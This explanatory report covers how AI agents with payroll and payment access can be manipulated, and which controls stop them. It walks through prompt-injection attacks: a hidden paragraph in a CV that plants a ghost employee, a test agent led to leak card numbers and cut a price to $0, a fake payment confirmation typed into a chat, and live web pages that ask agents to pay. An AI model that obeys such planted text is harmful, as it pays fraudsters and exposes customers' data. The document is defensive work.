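# Human approval and restricted permissions for AI agents that handle payroll and payments

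## How an AI agent can pay the wrong person, and two controls against it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools as well as writing text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an agent as a system that takes in material from its surroundings, keeps track of a task over many turns, plans a series of actions, and changes things outside itself through tools or other agents. The last ability is the one that matters for payments. A chatbot that misreads a document gives a bad answer, but an agent with payroll access can make the same mistake and add a stranger to the staff list, whom the company then pays on the next payday.

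Companies limit this danger by having software hold certain actions until a person approves them, and by withholding permissions that the agent does not need. How the agent accesses the payroll system determines what each measure can stop.

### How an agent reaches the payroll

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools. Each tool is one operation, such as listing employees or submitting a pay run, with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, ordinary software carries out the operation and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

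Most tools work through an API, the interface through which one program reads or changes data in another. Each request carries an access token, a string of characters that works much like a key card. The token's scopes are named permissions that determine what its holder may read or change. *Scopes*, a developer guide from the US payroll company Gusto, shows that a typical scope, such as `employees:read`, names the resource and then the action. Gusto rejects any live call outside the assigned scopes with a "403 Forbidden" error, and it advises developers to keep their scopes to the bare minimum. This advice follows the rule of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the permissions its task needs.

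Many companies now put an MCP server in front of their API. The server offers the company's tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The agent's software requests the list of tools and then sends calls to the server. Tools are designed to be "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on whatever text is in its context. A server may list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. But authorization is optional in MCP, so a company cannot assume that a connection that follows the standard uses a narrowly scoped token to limit the agent's access to the company's data.

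### Text that the agent takes for an instruction

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the documents and the results of earlier tool calls as one stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads, written so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that it is enough to control a web page, an email or a stored record that the model will later process.

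Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by putting the visitor's input in a slot whose contents the database never executes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent slot. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from quoted text. Developers can label outside text, train models to give it less weight, or screen it for known attacks. David C thinks these measures make attacks harder, but doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

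Some attacks contain no instruction. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that says the department head has approved it. That statement is a factual claim, and the agent should act on it if it is true. An agent that believes every such claim is easy to fool, but ignoring them all would mean disregarding real approvals. From this they argue informally that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument assumes that the agent cannot verify the claim. A company that records approvals in a separate system can check the claim there, which is a good reason not to rely on the agent's reading of the email.

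### A planted worker, in four steps

Suppose a company uses an agent to help with hiring. The agent reads CVs, arranges interviews and, once a candidate accepts, enters the new hire in the payroll system, using an access token with broad permissions. An applicant sends a CV that contains a paragraph in white text on a white background. The recruiter sees only a blank margin, but the agent's software extracts the paragraph with the rest of the text. The paragraph is written to look like a note from the personnel department announcing a new employee, with a salary, bank details and an instruction to include that person in the current pay run.

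In accounting, a ghost employee is someone on the payroll who does not work for the company. This type of fraud is much older than AI. To pay a ghost employee, the agent has to complete four steps, and Gusto's API requires a separate scope for each.

1. Create the worker. Gusto's *Create an employee* requires a first name, a last name and the scope `employees:manage`.
2. Attach a bank account. Gusto's *Create an employee bank account* requires a routing number, an account number, an account type and a label, under the scope `employee_payment_methods:write`. The same call updates the employee's payment method.
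3. Put an amount in the pay run. Gusto describes an unprocessed payroll as a template of fields, and `payrolls:write` lets a program change the values in them.
4. Submit the run. With `payrolls:run`, a program can use Gusto's *Submit payroll* to have the run calculated and processed.

The gap between the third and fourth steps allows for staging, which means preparing an action in full but not submitting it until someone approves it. In the sequence described in Gusto's *Regular Payroll*, a program updates the run and requests a preview of the calculated taxes, benefits and deductions. It submits the run in a separate call, so a person can read the preview before any money moves.

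Other payroll companies divide permissions differently. At Deel, a single scope, `people:write`, allows an agent to use *Create a direct employee*, *Add bank account* and *Update compensation*. A company that wants its agent to create workers but never add or change their bank accounts cannot enforce that with scopes alone. It would have to leave the bank-account tool off the agent's list or add its own check between the agent and Deel.

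### The confused deputy

In the planted-worker fraud, every request the payroll system receives is valid, since the token is genuine and the scopes cover every call. But the agent is using the company's authority on behalf of an applicant who has none.

Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having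 authority from two parties and no way to specify whose authority it was using for each task.

Hardy's remedy was for the user to give the compiler a capability, a reference that both identifies one file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would then never apply its own rights to a file name supplied by a stranger. David C thinks this would not fully protect a language model, which is "inherently confusable" and will sometimes confuse whose instructions to follow, however the developer arranges the text. The remaining option is to limit what a confused model can do. David C endorses a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. For example, an agent reading a job applicant's CV could not add employees, because the applicant is not allowed to.

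For the hiring company, this probably means using two agents, one that reads CVs and has no payroll tools, and another that enters new hires from a form that the personnel department fills in. The separation fails if the second agent also reads notes that the first copied from the CVs.

### Holding a step and withholding a permission

At an approval gate, software holds an action until an authorised person accepts or refuses it. In the example, the company could place one at the fourth step. The agent prepares the run, the software holds it, and the payroll manager notices the name of someone nobody hired. A gate at the first or second step would catch the fraud earlier.

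The manager can catch it only if the approval screen shows the right information. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, lists as a common mistake showing reviewers the proposed action without the data sources behind it or its likely consequences. A request to add an employee at an ordinary salary looks suspicious only if the manager can see that it came from an applicant's CV. AWS also recommends setting a time limit and normally blocking the action if no reviewer has answered by then.

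Withholding a permission works even when nobody is paying attention. If the token lacks `employees:manage`, the call to create the worker fails, whatever the model has read. The call also fails for legitimate hires, so a person has to enter those by hand.

`payrolls:run` is the natural permission to withhold because submitting the run moves the money, and without it the agent can't pay anyone itself. But the agent can still create the worker, attach the account and enter an amount. On Friday the payroll manager submits the run as usual, with her own valid permission, and pays the planted worker. Withholding `payrolls:run` prevents this payment only if she actually reads the run, so in practice it is an approval gate, and a weak one if she has no reason to look.

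The most direct control is to deny the agent permission to create employees. Withholding only the bank-account scope may not be enough. Wages can't be sent without an account, but the call that creates an employee has a self-onboarding option, which leaves the worker to supply the onboarding information instead of the payroll administrator. If that information includes bank details, the attacker can enter them. Accountants have long followed a similar rule, segregation of duties, under which no one person may both set up a payment and release it.

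Narrow permissions also don't stop the agent from misusing the access it still has. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) says of least privilege in general that it limits how far damage can spread but does not stop injected text from steering the agent towards harmful actions within its permissions.

### Rules inside and outside the model

The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent in its prompt never to add an employee without approval from the personnel department. The model may well follow this instruction most of the time. But it receives the instruction and the CV in the same stream of text, and a planted note claiming that the department has approved the hire appears to satisfy the rule.

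A rule enforced outside the model applies however the model interprets its input. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends treating a model's outputs as proposals, which ordinary software checks against fixed policy before anything happens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) assigns the job to a gateway, a program between the model and its tools that lists the tools the task needs and blocks calls to any others. One test of a safeguard is whether different words in the CV could change the outcome, which they could not if the token lacks the required scope.

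An approval gate can be enforced by software or left to the agent's judgment. If software intercepts every call to a payroll tool, the model cannot skip the gate. But if the prompt only tells the agent to ask before doing anything important, the agent decides what is important, and the CV can influence that decision. The Model Context Protocol strongly recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call (its wording is "SHOULD").

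Software outside the model can still check too little. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between which tools an agent has and whether a particular call, with its account and amount, is allowed. The scope `employee_payment_methods:write` determines only the first. Checking the account number's format does not help, because the attacker's account number is correctly formatted. Mellafe Zuvic proposes a policy that lists verified accounts and limits amounts. The company's staff write the policy and keep it where the model's output cannot alter it. If the agent could add entries to the list, an attacker could have it add their account and then pay it.

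### Which actions need a person

Requiring a person to approve every action is impractical. An agent that works through two hundred applications may make several hundred calls, nearly all of them harmless reads, and a reviewer who must approve each one will soon do so without looking, which is known as approval fatigue. AWS therefore suggests tiers, in which reads need no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. For payroll, three properties of an action help decide which tier it belongs in.

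A payroll payment becomes much harder to reverse once someone submits the run. Before then, a person can correct an amount in it. After submission, Gusto's *Cancel a payroll* works only until 4 p.m. Pacific time on the payroll deadline. It needs the same `payrolls:run` scope as submission, so an agent that cannot submit a run cannot cancel one either. Once the transfer has settled, Nacha, which writes the rules for the US bank-transfer network, requires a reversal to reach the receiving bank within five banking days. Stockman Bank's *Reversals* gives the permitted reasons as a wrong amount, a wrong account number, a duplicate or a wrong date. Paying an invented worker the intended sum into the intended account does not clearly fit any of these. The receiving bank also need not post the reversal if the payee has closed the account or if the reversal would overdraw it, as it would if a thief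 had emptied the account. Under Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the company's bank can still request the money back for any reason, but the receiving bank may decline.

A limit on payment size is easy to check and stops an absurdly large bonus, but it does not stop payments to a fake employee on a normal salary. Any limit low enough to block that salary would also block legitimate salaries.

Whether the payee is new is the better signal here. Every planted worker needs an account that the company has never paid before. So does every real new hire, but new hires are few compared with wage payments. A company of three hundred that hires two people a month would have two new accounts to examine rather than three hundred payments.

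The agent should not apply these tests itself. A model that has read the planted note may rate the new worker as routine, so AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision on risk. Standing approvals, which let a reviewer accept a pattern once and have later matches go through automatically, need the same caution. A standing approval for an unchanged salary into an unchanged account adds very little risk, but one that covered all new bank accounts would allow the planted worker to be paid without review.

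## Ghost employees and diverted wages before AI agents

A dishonest payroll clerk can carry out all four steps of the planted-worker fraud without an AI agent. Long before language models existed, employers tried to prevent this by giving the steps to different people and having one person check another's work. Companies now apply the same ideas to agents by withholding permissions and adding approval gates, but the older controls rest on an assumption about people that may not hold for software.

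### How a ghost employee draws a salary

A payroll clerk can create a ghost employee by inventing a person, or by keeping a real employee on the books after she has left and replacing her bank details with his own. A salaried ghost takes less work than an hourly one because a salary repeats until someone stops it, while hourly wages need a timesheet each period, which a supervisor may have to sign. The fraud also has no obvious victim, since every real employee still receives the right wages. A department head who sees only total staff costs may not notice one more salary.

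The most recent figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) conducts every two years, asking its examiners about frauds that people committed against their own employers. Of the 2,402 cases, 227 involved payroll fraud, or 10% by ACFE's count. The median loss was $63,000, and the median scheme ran for 13 months before anyone detected it. That works out at about $4,800 a month, roughly one ordinary salary. In the 79 payroll cases for which ACFE gives a breakdown, a quarter of the losses were $18,000 or less and a quarter were $230,000 or more.

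ACFE's payroll category includes false overtime claims and inflated commissions as well as ghost employees, and does not give separate losses for each. The survey asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which probably pushes the losses up. The 10% is a share of investigated frauds, so it doesn't measure how many employers have a ghost on the payroll. The survey can't include undiscovered frauds, so the typical fraud may last longer than 13 months.

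Bookkeeping checks uncover few of these schemes. Across all types of fraud, ACFE found that tips exposed 43% of cases and account reconciliation only 5%. More than half of the tips came from employees.

### A real employee and a different account

A thief can also steal wages without adding anyone to the payroll, by changing the account number on a real employee's record shortly before payday. The employer then sends the correct amount to the wrong account. This is a diverted direct deposit ("direct deposit" is the American term for wages paid straight into a bank account).

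When a thief diverts an employee's wages, the number of employees and the total stay the same and every name is familiar, so a manager who checks the run against last month's will see nothing wrong. The employee will notice, usually on payday when her wages do not arrive. A diversion therefore tends to be discovered much sooner than a ghost employee, but by then the thief has one salary, and he can divert many employees' wages at once.

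The thief may be a colleague or an outsider, but ACFE's figures cover only frauds by people who work for the victim organisation.

The two frauds call for checks at different points. An employer can catch a ghost employee by asking who hired the person. To catch a diversion, someone has to ask the employee before the next pay run whether she changed her bank.

### Dividing the payroll among five people

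The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, sets out segregation of duties for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. The Green Book tells managers to consider separating authority over a transaction, custody of the asset and the accounting for it. Iowa State University's staff policy, *Segregation of Duties*, states more concretely that no individual should be in a position to initiate, approve and review the same action.

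The Green Book's rule is a general one. Applied to payroll, it might produce a division like this:

| Job | Who does it | What that person should be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Add a worker | A personnel officer, working from a signed offer | Prepare or approve the pay run |
| Change bank details | A records clerk, after confirming the request with the employee | Prepare or approve the pay run |
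| Prepare the run | A payroll clerk, working from approved hours and salaries | Add workers or change accounts |
| Approve the run | A finance manager | Edit the run or the records behind it |
| Reconcile | An accountant, who compares the bank statement with the approved run and the staff list | Make or approve payments |

Under this division, the payroll clerk could pay a ghost but can't create one. The personnel officer can, and a salaried ghost would then appear in the payroll run without any help from the clerk. The finance manager can catch it by comparing new names with signed offers, as long as the personnel officer didn't sign the offers herself. If the manager misses it, the accountant can still catch it by comparing the payments with a staff list from the department heads. Comparing them with the personnel database wouldn't reveal the ghost, because the database already contains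 it.

The manager who approves payroll runs should not be able to edit them, because a person who can do both can bypass everyone else. ACFE's examiners named the overriding of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases and a lack of controls in 33%.

GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event, from detective controls, which discover it afterwards. It advises managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the most cost-efficient. Payroll reconciliation is a detective control, because by the time the accountant has the bank statement, the money is in the thief's account and the employer has only a limited right to reverse the payment.

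GAO also points out that checking detailed items is generally more precise than checking aggregates. By that standard, a manager who approves a single total for the month's wages exercises a weaker control than one who reads a list of new workers and changed bank accounts.

Many small firms don't have five people to spare. The Green Book tells managers to design alternative controls where they cannot divide the work. The owner might read the names in each pay run, or require the payroll clerk to take a holiday while a colleague does the job and may notice a ghost employee. ACFE's figures suggest that small firms need such controls. Payroll fraud featured in 13% of cases at organisations with fewer than 100 employees, against 8% at larger ones, and only 41% of the small organisations had management review, against 79% of the larger. Organisations that rotated jobs or required holidays had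 a median loss of $65,000 across all frauds, compared with $128,000 at those that did neither. They probably had other good controls too, so rotation and holidays may not explain the whole difference.

The controls for agents closely resemble these. GAO gives the example of a manager authorising a transaction in an automated workflow, which is an approval gate. GAO also lists access controls that restrict systems to authorised users, and scopes similarly limit what programs can access.

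### What the law asks of companies

Federal executive agencies must follow the Green Book. Morrison, the GAO assistant director who oversaw the 2025 revision, notes that state and local agencies and nonprofit organisations may also adopt it. Companies more often use the *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). GAO keeps its own standards consistent with that framework.

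For companies listed in the United States, the main legal duty comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Every year, management must assess the company's internal control over financial reporting against a recognised framework, usually COSO's, and publish the result in the annual report. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

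The section does not list the controls a company must have or specify who may add a worker or change a bank account. A company may give either job to software if it can defend the arrangement to its auditor.

Section 404 also focuses on problems large enough to matter to the company's accounts. A loss of $63,000 would rarely be material at a listed company, so the company could have a ghost employee for a year and still correctly report that its controls were effective. A clean report under section 404 is therefore weak evidence that the company's payroll agent could not pay someone who is not an employee.

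### The "payroll pirate" attacks on universities

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a group it tracks as Storm-2657, which was breaking into employees' accounts and redirecting their salaries. The security industry calls this a "payroll pirate" attack. The group mainly targeted US universities and made the changes in Workday, an online personnel and payroll system.

Microsoft had found 11 compromised accounts at three universities since March 2025. The group used them to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their login details, to nearly 6,000 email accounts at 25 universities. Microsoft does not report how many salaries were stolen or how much money was lost in total.

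The attack began with emails that university employees might open. Some warned of an illness on campus and asked recipients to check whether they had been exposed, while others mentioned a misconduct report or appeared to come from the personnel department. Several linked to a Google Docs page, a kind of link that is common at universities, and the page sent the reader on to a site that the group controlled. At one organisation, 500 people received the illness email and about 10% reported it as suspicious, which is a fairly good response but didn't protect anyone who had already clicked.

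Some of the accounts had no multifactor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, often a code. For accounts with MFA, the group used a fake sign-in page between the victim and the real page. When the victim entered a password and a code, the attackers used both before the code expired.

This gave them access to the victim's mailbox. They created an inbox rule that hid or deleted every message from Workday, sometimes using only a row of dots as the rule's name. The university used single sign-on, in which one login opens several systems, so the attackers could go straight from the mailbox to the employee's Workday profile and replace the bank account. Workday emailed a warning about the change, but the rule hid or deleted it. In one case, logs published by Microsoft show the inbox rule and the payroll change on the same day, 14 August 2025. The attackers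 also registered their own phone numbers for MFA so they could log in again without the victim's help.

Microsoft stresses that the attacks did not exploit any vulnerability in Workday. The system received a request from an employee's valid login to change that employee's own bank details, which employees are allowed to do. As with the planted worker, the request itself contained nothing irregular.

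Microsoft's main remedy is phishing-resistant MFA, such as a security key or a passkey. These work only with the genuine site's address, so a fake sign-in page can't capture a usable login. This would probably have kept the group out of the accounts it entered by phishing. Microsoft recommends enforcing it especially for privileged roles, but this attack didn't require privileged accounts. Any employee who can redirect a salary online needs the same protection, even if the salary is only her own.

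Segregation of duties suggests a second control, on the payroll side, which Microsoft does not discuss. In the attack it describes, a single login was enough to request the new account and put it into effect. A records clerk who phoned the employee before accepting the change would very likely have stopped that diversion. The clerk would have to use a number on file well before the request, since the attackers controlled the mailbox and were adding their own phone numbers. Approving the whole pay run would probably have achieved little, because the names and amounts were all correct.

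An AI agent with access to both payroll and email could also be manipulated into changing bank details and then deleting the email alert that the company relies on to reveal the change. The company should send such alerts to a mailbox that the agent can't open.

### When one model holds both roles

No experiment lies behind the comparison between payroll staff and agents that follows. It is reasoning from how the older controls work.

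Segregation of duties forces a thief to find a partner, who may refuse, demand a share or report the approach. GAO acknowledges that the control can fail if two or more employees act together, and ACFE found that two or more people took part in 49% of all the frauds in its study. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. The study could not count people who gave up because they could not act alone, so the 49% figure does not measure how often divided duties fail.

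Suppose one agent both adds workers and approves pay runs. Even if the company gives it separate access tokens and job descriptions for the two tasks, an attacker has to deceive only one agent. A planted paragraph that persuades the agent to create a fake worker is still in its context when it decides whether to approve the payment. The fraud requires no collusion, just as when an employer gives one clerk both jobs.

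Separating permissions between two agents, so that one adds workers and the other approves payments, can fail if both run on the same model and read the applicant's CV. The same paragraph in the CV can mislead each agent separately, so the attacker doesn't need them to collude.

The value of the second agent depends on how often it is fooled when the first one has been. If a text fools the first agent with probability *p* and then fools the second with probability *q*, the fraud succeeds with probability *p* × *q*. If both are 10%, the attacker succeeds in 1% of attempts. If *p* is still 10% but *q* is 90%, the attacker succeeds in 9% of attempts, and the second agent has barely helped. These numbers are illustrative. In practice, *q* will depend on the model, the instructions and the wording of the attack.

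One reason to expect *q* to be high is that an attacker who knows which model a company uses can test different wordings on his own copy until he finds one that works in both roles. A dishonest clerk can't rehearse a conversation with a colleague in this way. But the second agent may have instructions to look for fraud, and the same model can respond very differently to the same document under different instructions. A company could measure this by giving both agents planted texts, and it should do so before counting them as two separate checks.

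Two clerks may also believe the same forged email, so a careful payroll office telephones the employee instead of asking a second clerk to read the message. Running a second agent on a different model may likewise help, but an attack that fools one model may fool another. Giving the second agent different evidence is probably more important. If it sees only the proposed payment and a list of signed offers, and none of the first agent's notes, the planted paragraph never reaches it. This comparison is simple enough that ordinary software could make it without a second model.

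Some older protections have no equivalent for agents. GAO notes that a greater likelihood of detection and prosecution can deter potential fraudsters, but an agent has no job or liberty to lose, and the person who wrote the planted text may be in another country. There could also be fewer tips, because if agents take over most of the work in a payroll office, fewer employees will be there to question a name they don't recognise. A company that replaces payroll clerks with agents should therefore expect to rely more on preventive controls.

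## Manipulated agents that could spend money or change prices

Security researchers have manipulated AI agents into cutting the price of a trip to zero, booking a flight that nobody had paid for and buying a fake software licence. All of these agents were test systems, and none handled payroll. But the fake licence was on sale on a live website, which its author had written to trap agents that can make payments.

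### A travel agent that could edit its own prices

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an AI travel agent that researchers at the security company Tenable built so that they could attack it. They used Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees build agents without writing code, and stored invented customer details and card numbers in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and data. The agent could create, look up and update reservations with no person involved, and the researchers instructed it to stay within certain limits.

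When the researchers asked the agent which tools it had, it declined to answer. They reworded the request to resemble part of the agent's own instructions, and it listed all its tools. They then asked for three reservations by number and received card details for all three.

The researchers had tried to prevent this by giving the agent a tool that fetches a single record instead of several, expecting each customer to see only one reservation. The agent called the tool three times. The tool limited how many records each call returned, but not whose records they were, and nothing checked that a reservation belonged to the customer asking for it. The software that fetches the record should make that check, using the customer's login and ignoring what the customer types. Tenable also advises companies to split up data stores that hold sensitive material, and a tool for looking up travel dates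 doesn't need to return card numbers.

Next the researchers told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent made the change with the same update tool that lets customers change their dates or add a guest.

Tenable's agent had permission to edit every field in a reservation record, including the dates, the number of guests and the price, but it needed to edit only a few of them. A customer has good reasons to change the dates but should never set the price. Permission to edit a record covers every field unless someone restricts it, for example by using field-level permissions, which cover only specified fields.

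A company can restrict which fields the agent can change, either in the database, if it allows this, or in the tool. Suppose the agent's only tool for updating reservations accepts a reservation number and two dates. The tool has no input for a price, so no wording can make the agent set one. When a customer adds a night, ordinary software can recalculate the price from a price list that the agent can't edit. Tenable recommends limiting write access to specific fields even if the company has to restructure its data.

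Requiring human approval for price changes would also have stopped the free trip, but it would be a poor choice here because a person would have to review changes that software can calculate correctly. The company loses nothing by withholding the price field from the agent, which never needed it.

Similarly, an agent that updates employees' home addresses doesn't need to edit their salaries or account numbers, which may be in the same record.

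Tenable sells products for securing AI systems, and it doesn't name the model it tested or say how many of its attempts failed. Its test shows that this mistake is easy to make, but not how many companies have made it.

### A payment that existed only in the conversation

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes an attack on Varda, an AI travel agent that Akamai, a cloud and security company, invented for the purpose, so no airline lost money. Varda could search for and book flights, take and refund payments, and send email. Amit calls it representative of how companies build such agents.

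Varda's instructions forbade it to confirm a booking without a record of a successful payment. Normally, the customer chooses a flight and pays, the payment server returns a transaction number, and Varda passes this number to the booking tool. The attacker chose a flight costing $602.24 and, instead of paying, put a fake payment confirmation into the chat. Because the conversation now contained what looked like an approved payment, Varda booked the seat, as its instructions appeared to allow.

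The flight server required a transaction number, which could still have prevented the booking. But it accepted any number in the right format, including one the attacker had made up. Its designers had assumed that the agent would verify the payment, but the agent's only information about the payment came from the conversation.

Amit's remedy is for the flight server to look up the transaction number in the payment database before it issues a ticket. The server should also confirm that the payment succeeded, that the amount matches the fare, that the same customer paid it and that no other booking has used it. Otherwise, a customer who once paid $20 for extra luggage could present that genuine transaction number again for a $600 flight.

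If the flight server queries the payment database directly, nothing in the chat can change the answer. Varda's instructions could have required it to use its payment retrieval tool every time, but the result would have come back into the same conversation, where the attacker could imitate it too.

The same applies to approval of a pay run. Suppose the payroll agent receives a message saying that the finance manager has approved this month's wages. The payroll system can check this if the manager approves runs by logging in to it herself and it records her name, the time and the run she approved. When the agent submits the run, the system looks for this record and ignores the message.

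The approval record must also cover the contents of the payroll run, or the agent could get a legitimate run approved and then add a worker. One common technique is to store a hash of the approved version. A hash is a short string computed from the contents, and it changes if any name, amount or account number changes. The payroll system computes the hash again at submission and rejects the run if the two hashes differ. The agent's access token must also lack permission to write approval records, or an attacker could make the agent approve its own run.

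Amit also wants a person to confirm high-value actions, in a step outside the agent's logic. For a single flight this seems unnecessary, because the lookup gives an exact answer without taking up anyone's time. A person is more useful for questions that no record can settle, such as whether an unusually large bonus is a mistake.

Akamai sells a firewall that screens conversations for attacks like this one, and Amit recommends using such a filter in addition to the database check. A filter might stop an attacker earlier, while he is still asking about the booking rules. But unlike the database check, which rejects every invented number, a filter has to recognise each new imitation.

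### Live websites that ask agents for money

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, reports two live campaigns against AI agents. Zscaler's research team, ThreatLabz, found websites with hidden text addressed to agents.

The first campaign used a site disguised as documentation for a software library. The attacker filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming problem might find it. Hidden text presented buying a $3 licence as the routine way to fix an error, and the site accepted payment by card or in cryptocurrency (about 0.0012 ether). ThreatLabz linked the attacker to ten code repositories that pointed to similar sites.

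Zscaler's ThreatLabz built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool to test whether it would pay. It ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with no real money and no spending limit. Of the 26 models it tried, four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler reports only one outcome per model, so the test can't show how often any of the four would pay.

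The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The hidden text presented the imitation as the official site but contained no payment request, so ThreatLabz removed the payment tool and tested whether models would recognise the fake. None of the 26 models accepted it when they also had the real DeBank site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. A payroll office could similarly give its agent a verified list of payees to compare with each payment request.

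Agents probably lost no money to these sites. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), mentions "financial losses". But the entry is marked as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report does not support the claim. The four models paid with pretend money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that they came from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person. Zscaler does not mention completed card payments. But a company might overlook a $3 charge, so the absence of reported losses is weak evidence that there were none.

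The simplest protection against the licence scam would be to withhold the payment tool, since a coding assistant can read documentation and write code without one. A company that wants its assistant to buy licences could require a person to approve each new payee before the first payment. A spending limit would not have stopped this scam, because almost any useful limit would allow a $3 payment. It would, however, cap the total lost to many small payments.

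Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found a web page with complete instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. A spending limit below $5,000 would stop that payment.

These traps seem to be increasing. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google scanned an archive of public web pages and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The percentage doesn't show how common such injections are, and neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

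### How often attacks succeed against current models

Several of the models that paid for the fake licence are old, and newer ones resist injection much better. The best public figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, then uses their attacks to test models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in one competition, and that no model withstood them all.

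The success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. These figures give the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Gray Swan test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 attacks | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Public tracker, late 2026 | 2.3% |
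| Gemini 4 Carbon | Public tracker, late 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Public tracker, late 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Public tracker, late 2026 | 94.3% |

The figures for the smaller set come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). That set covered 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The figures for the larger set come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set, which suggests that the larger set's attacks were harder, so GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 5's 2.0%.

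The newest results are from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for which Gray Swan tests the models itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally easier to manipulate. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. The choice of model matters a great deal, since 15 attempts almost always succeed against Nemotron and rarely against the leading models.

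How well an agent resists manipulation also depends on its task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to manipulate Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. A company therefore can't assume that a coding test score applies to an agent that reads CVs.

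Safeguards around the model can further reduce how often attacks succeed. The Space Lab reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.70% of the time without safeguards, and that none succeeded across 129 scenarios once Anthropic added software to screen what the model reads and review risky actions. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic says the model is nearly immune in its own software. This slightly overstates the result, because if each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

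Skilled attackers wrote Gray Swan's attacks, so a typical planted paragraph would probably succeed less often. A skilled attacker who targets one company's agent might succeed more often. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of longer office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company sells AI security, so it has an interest in finding such failures.

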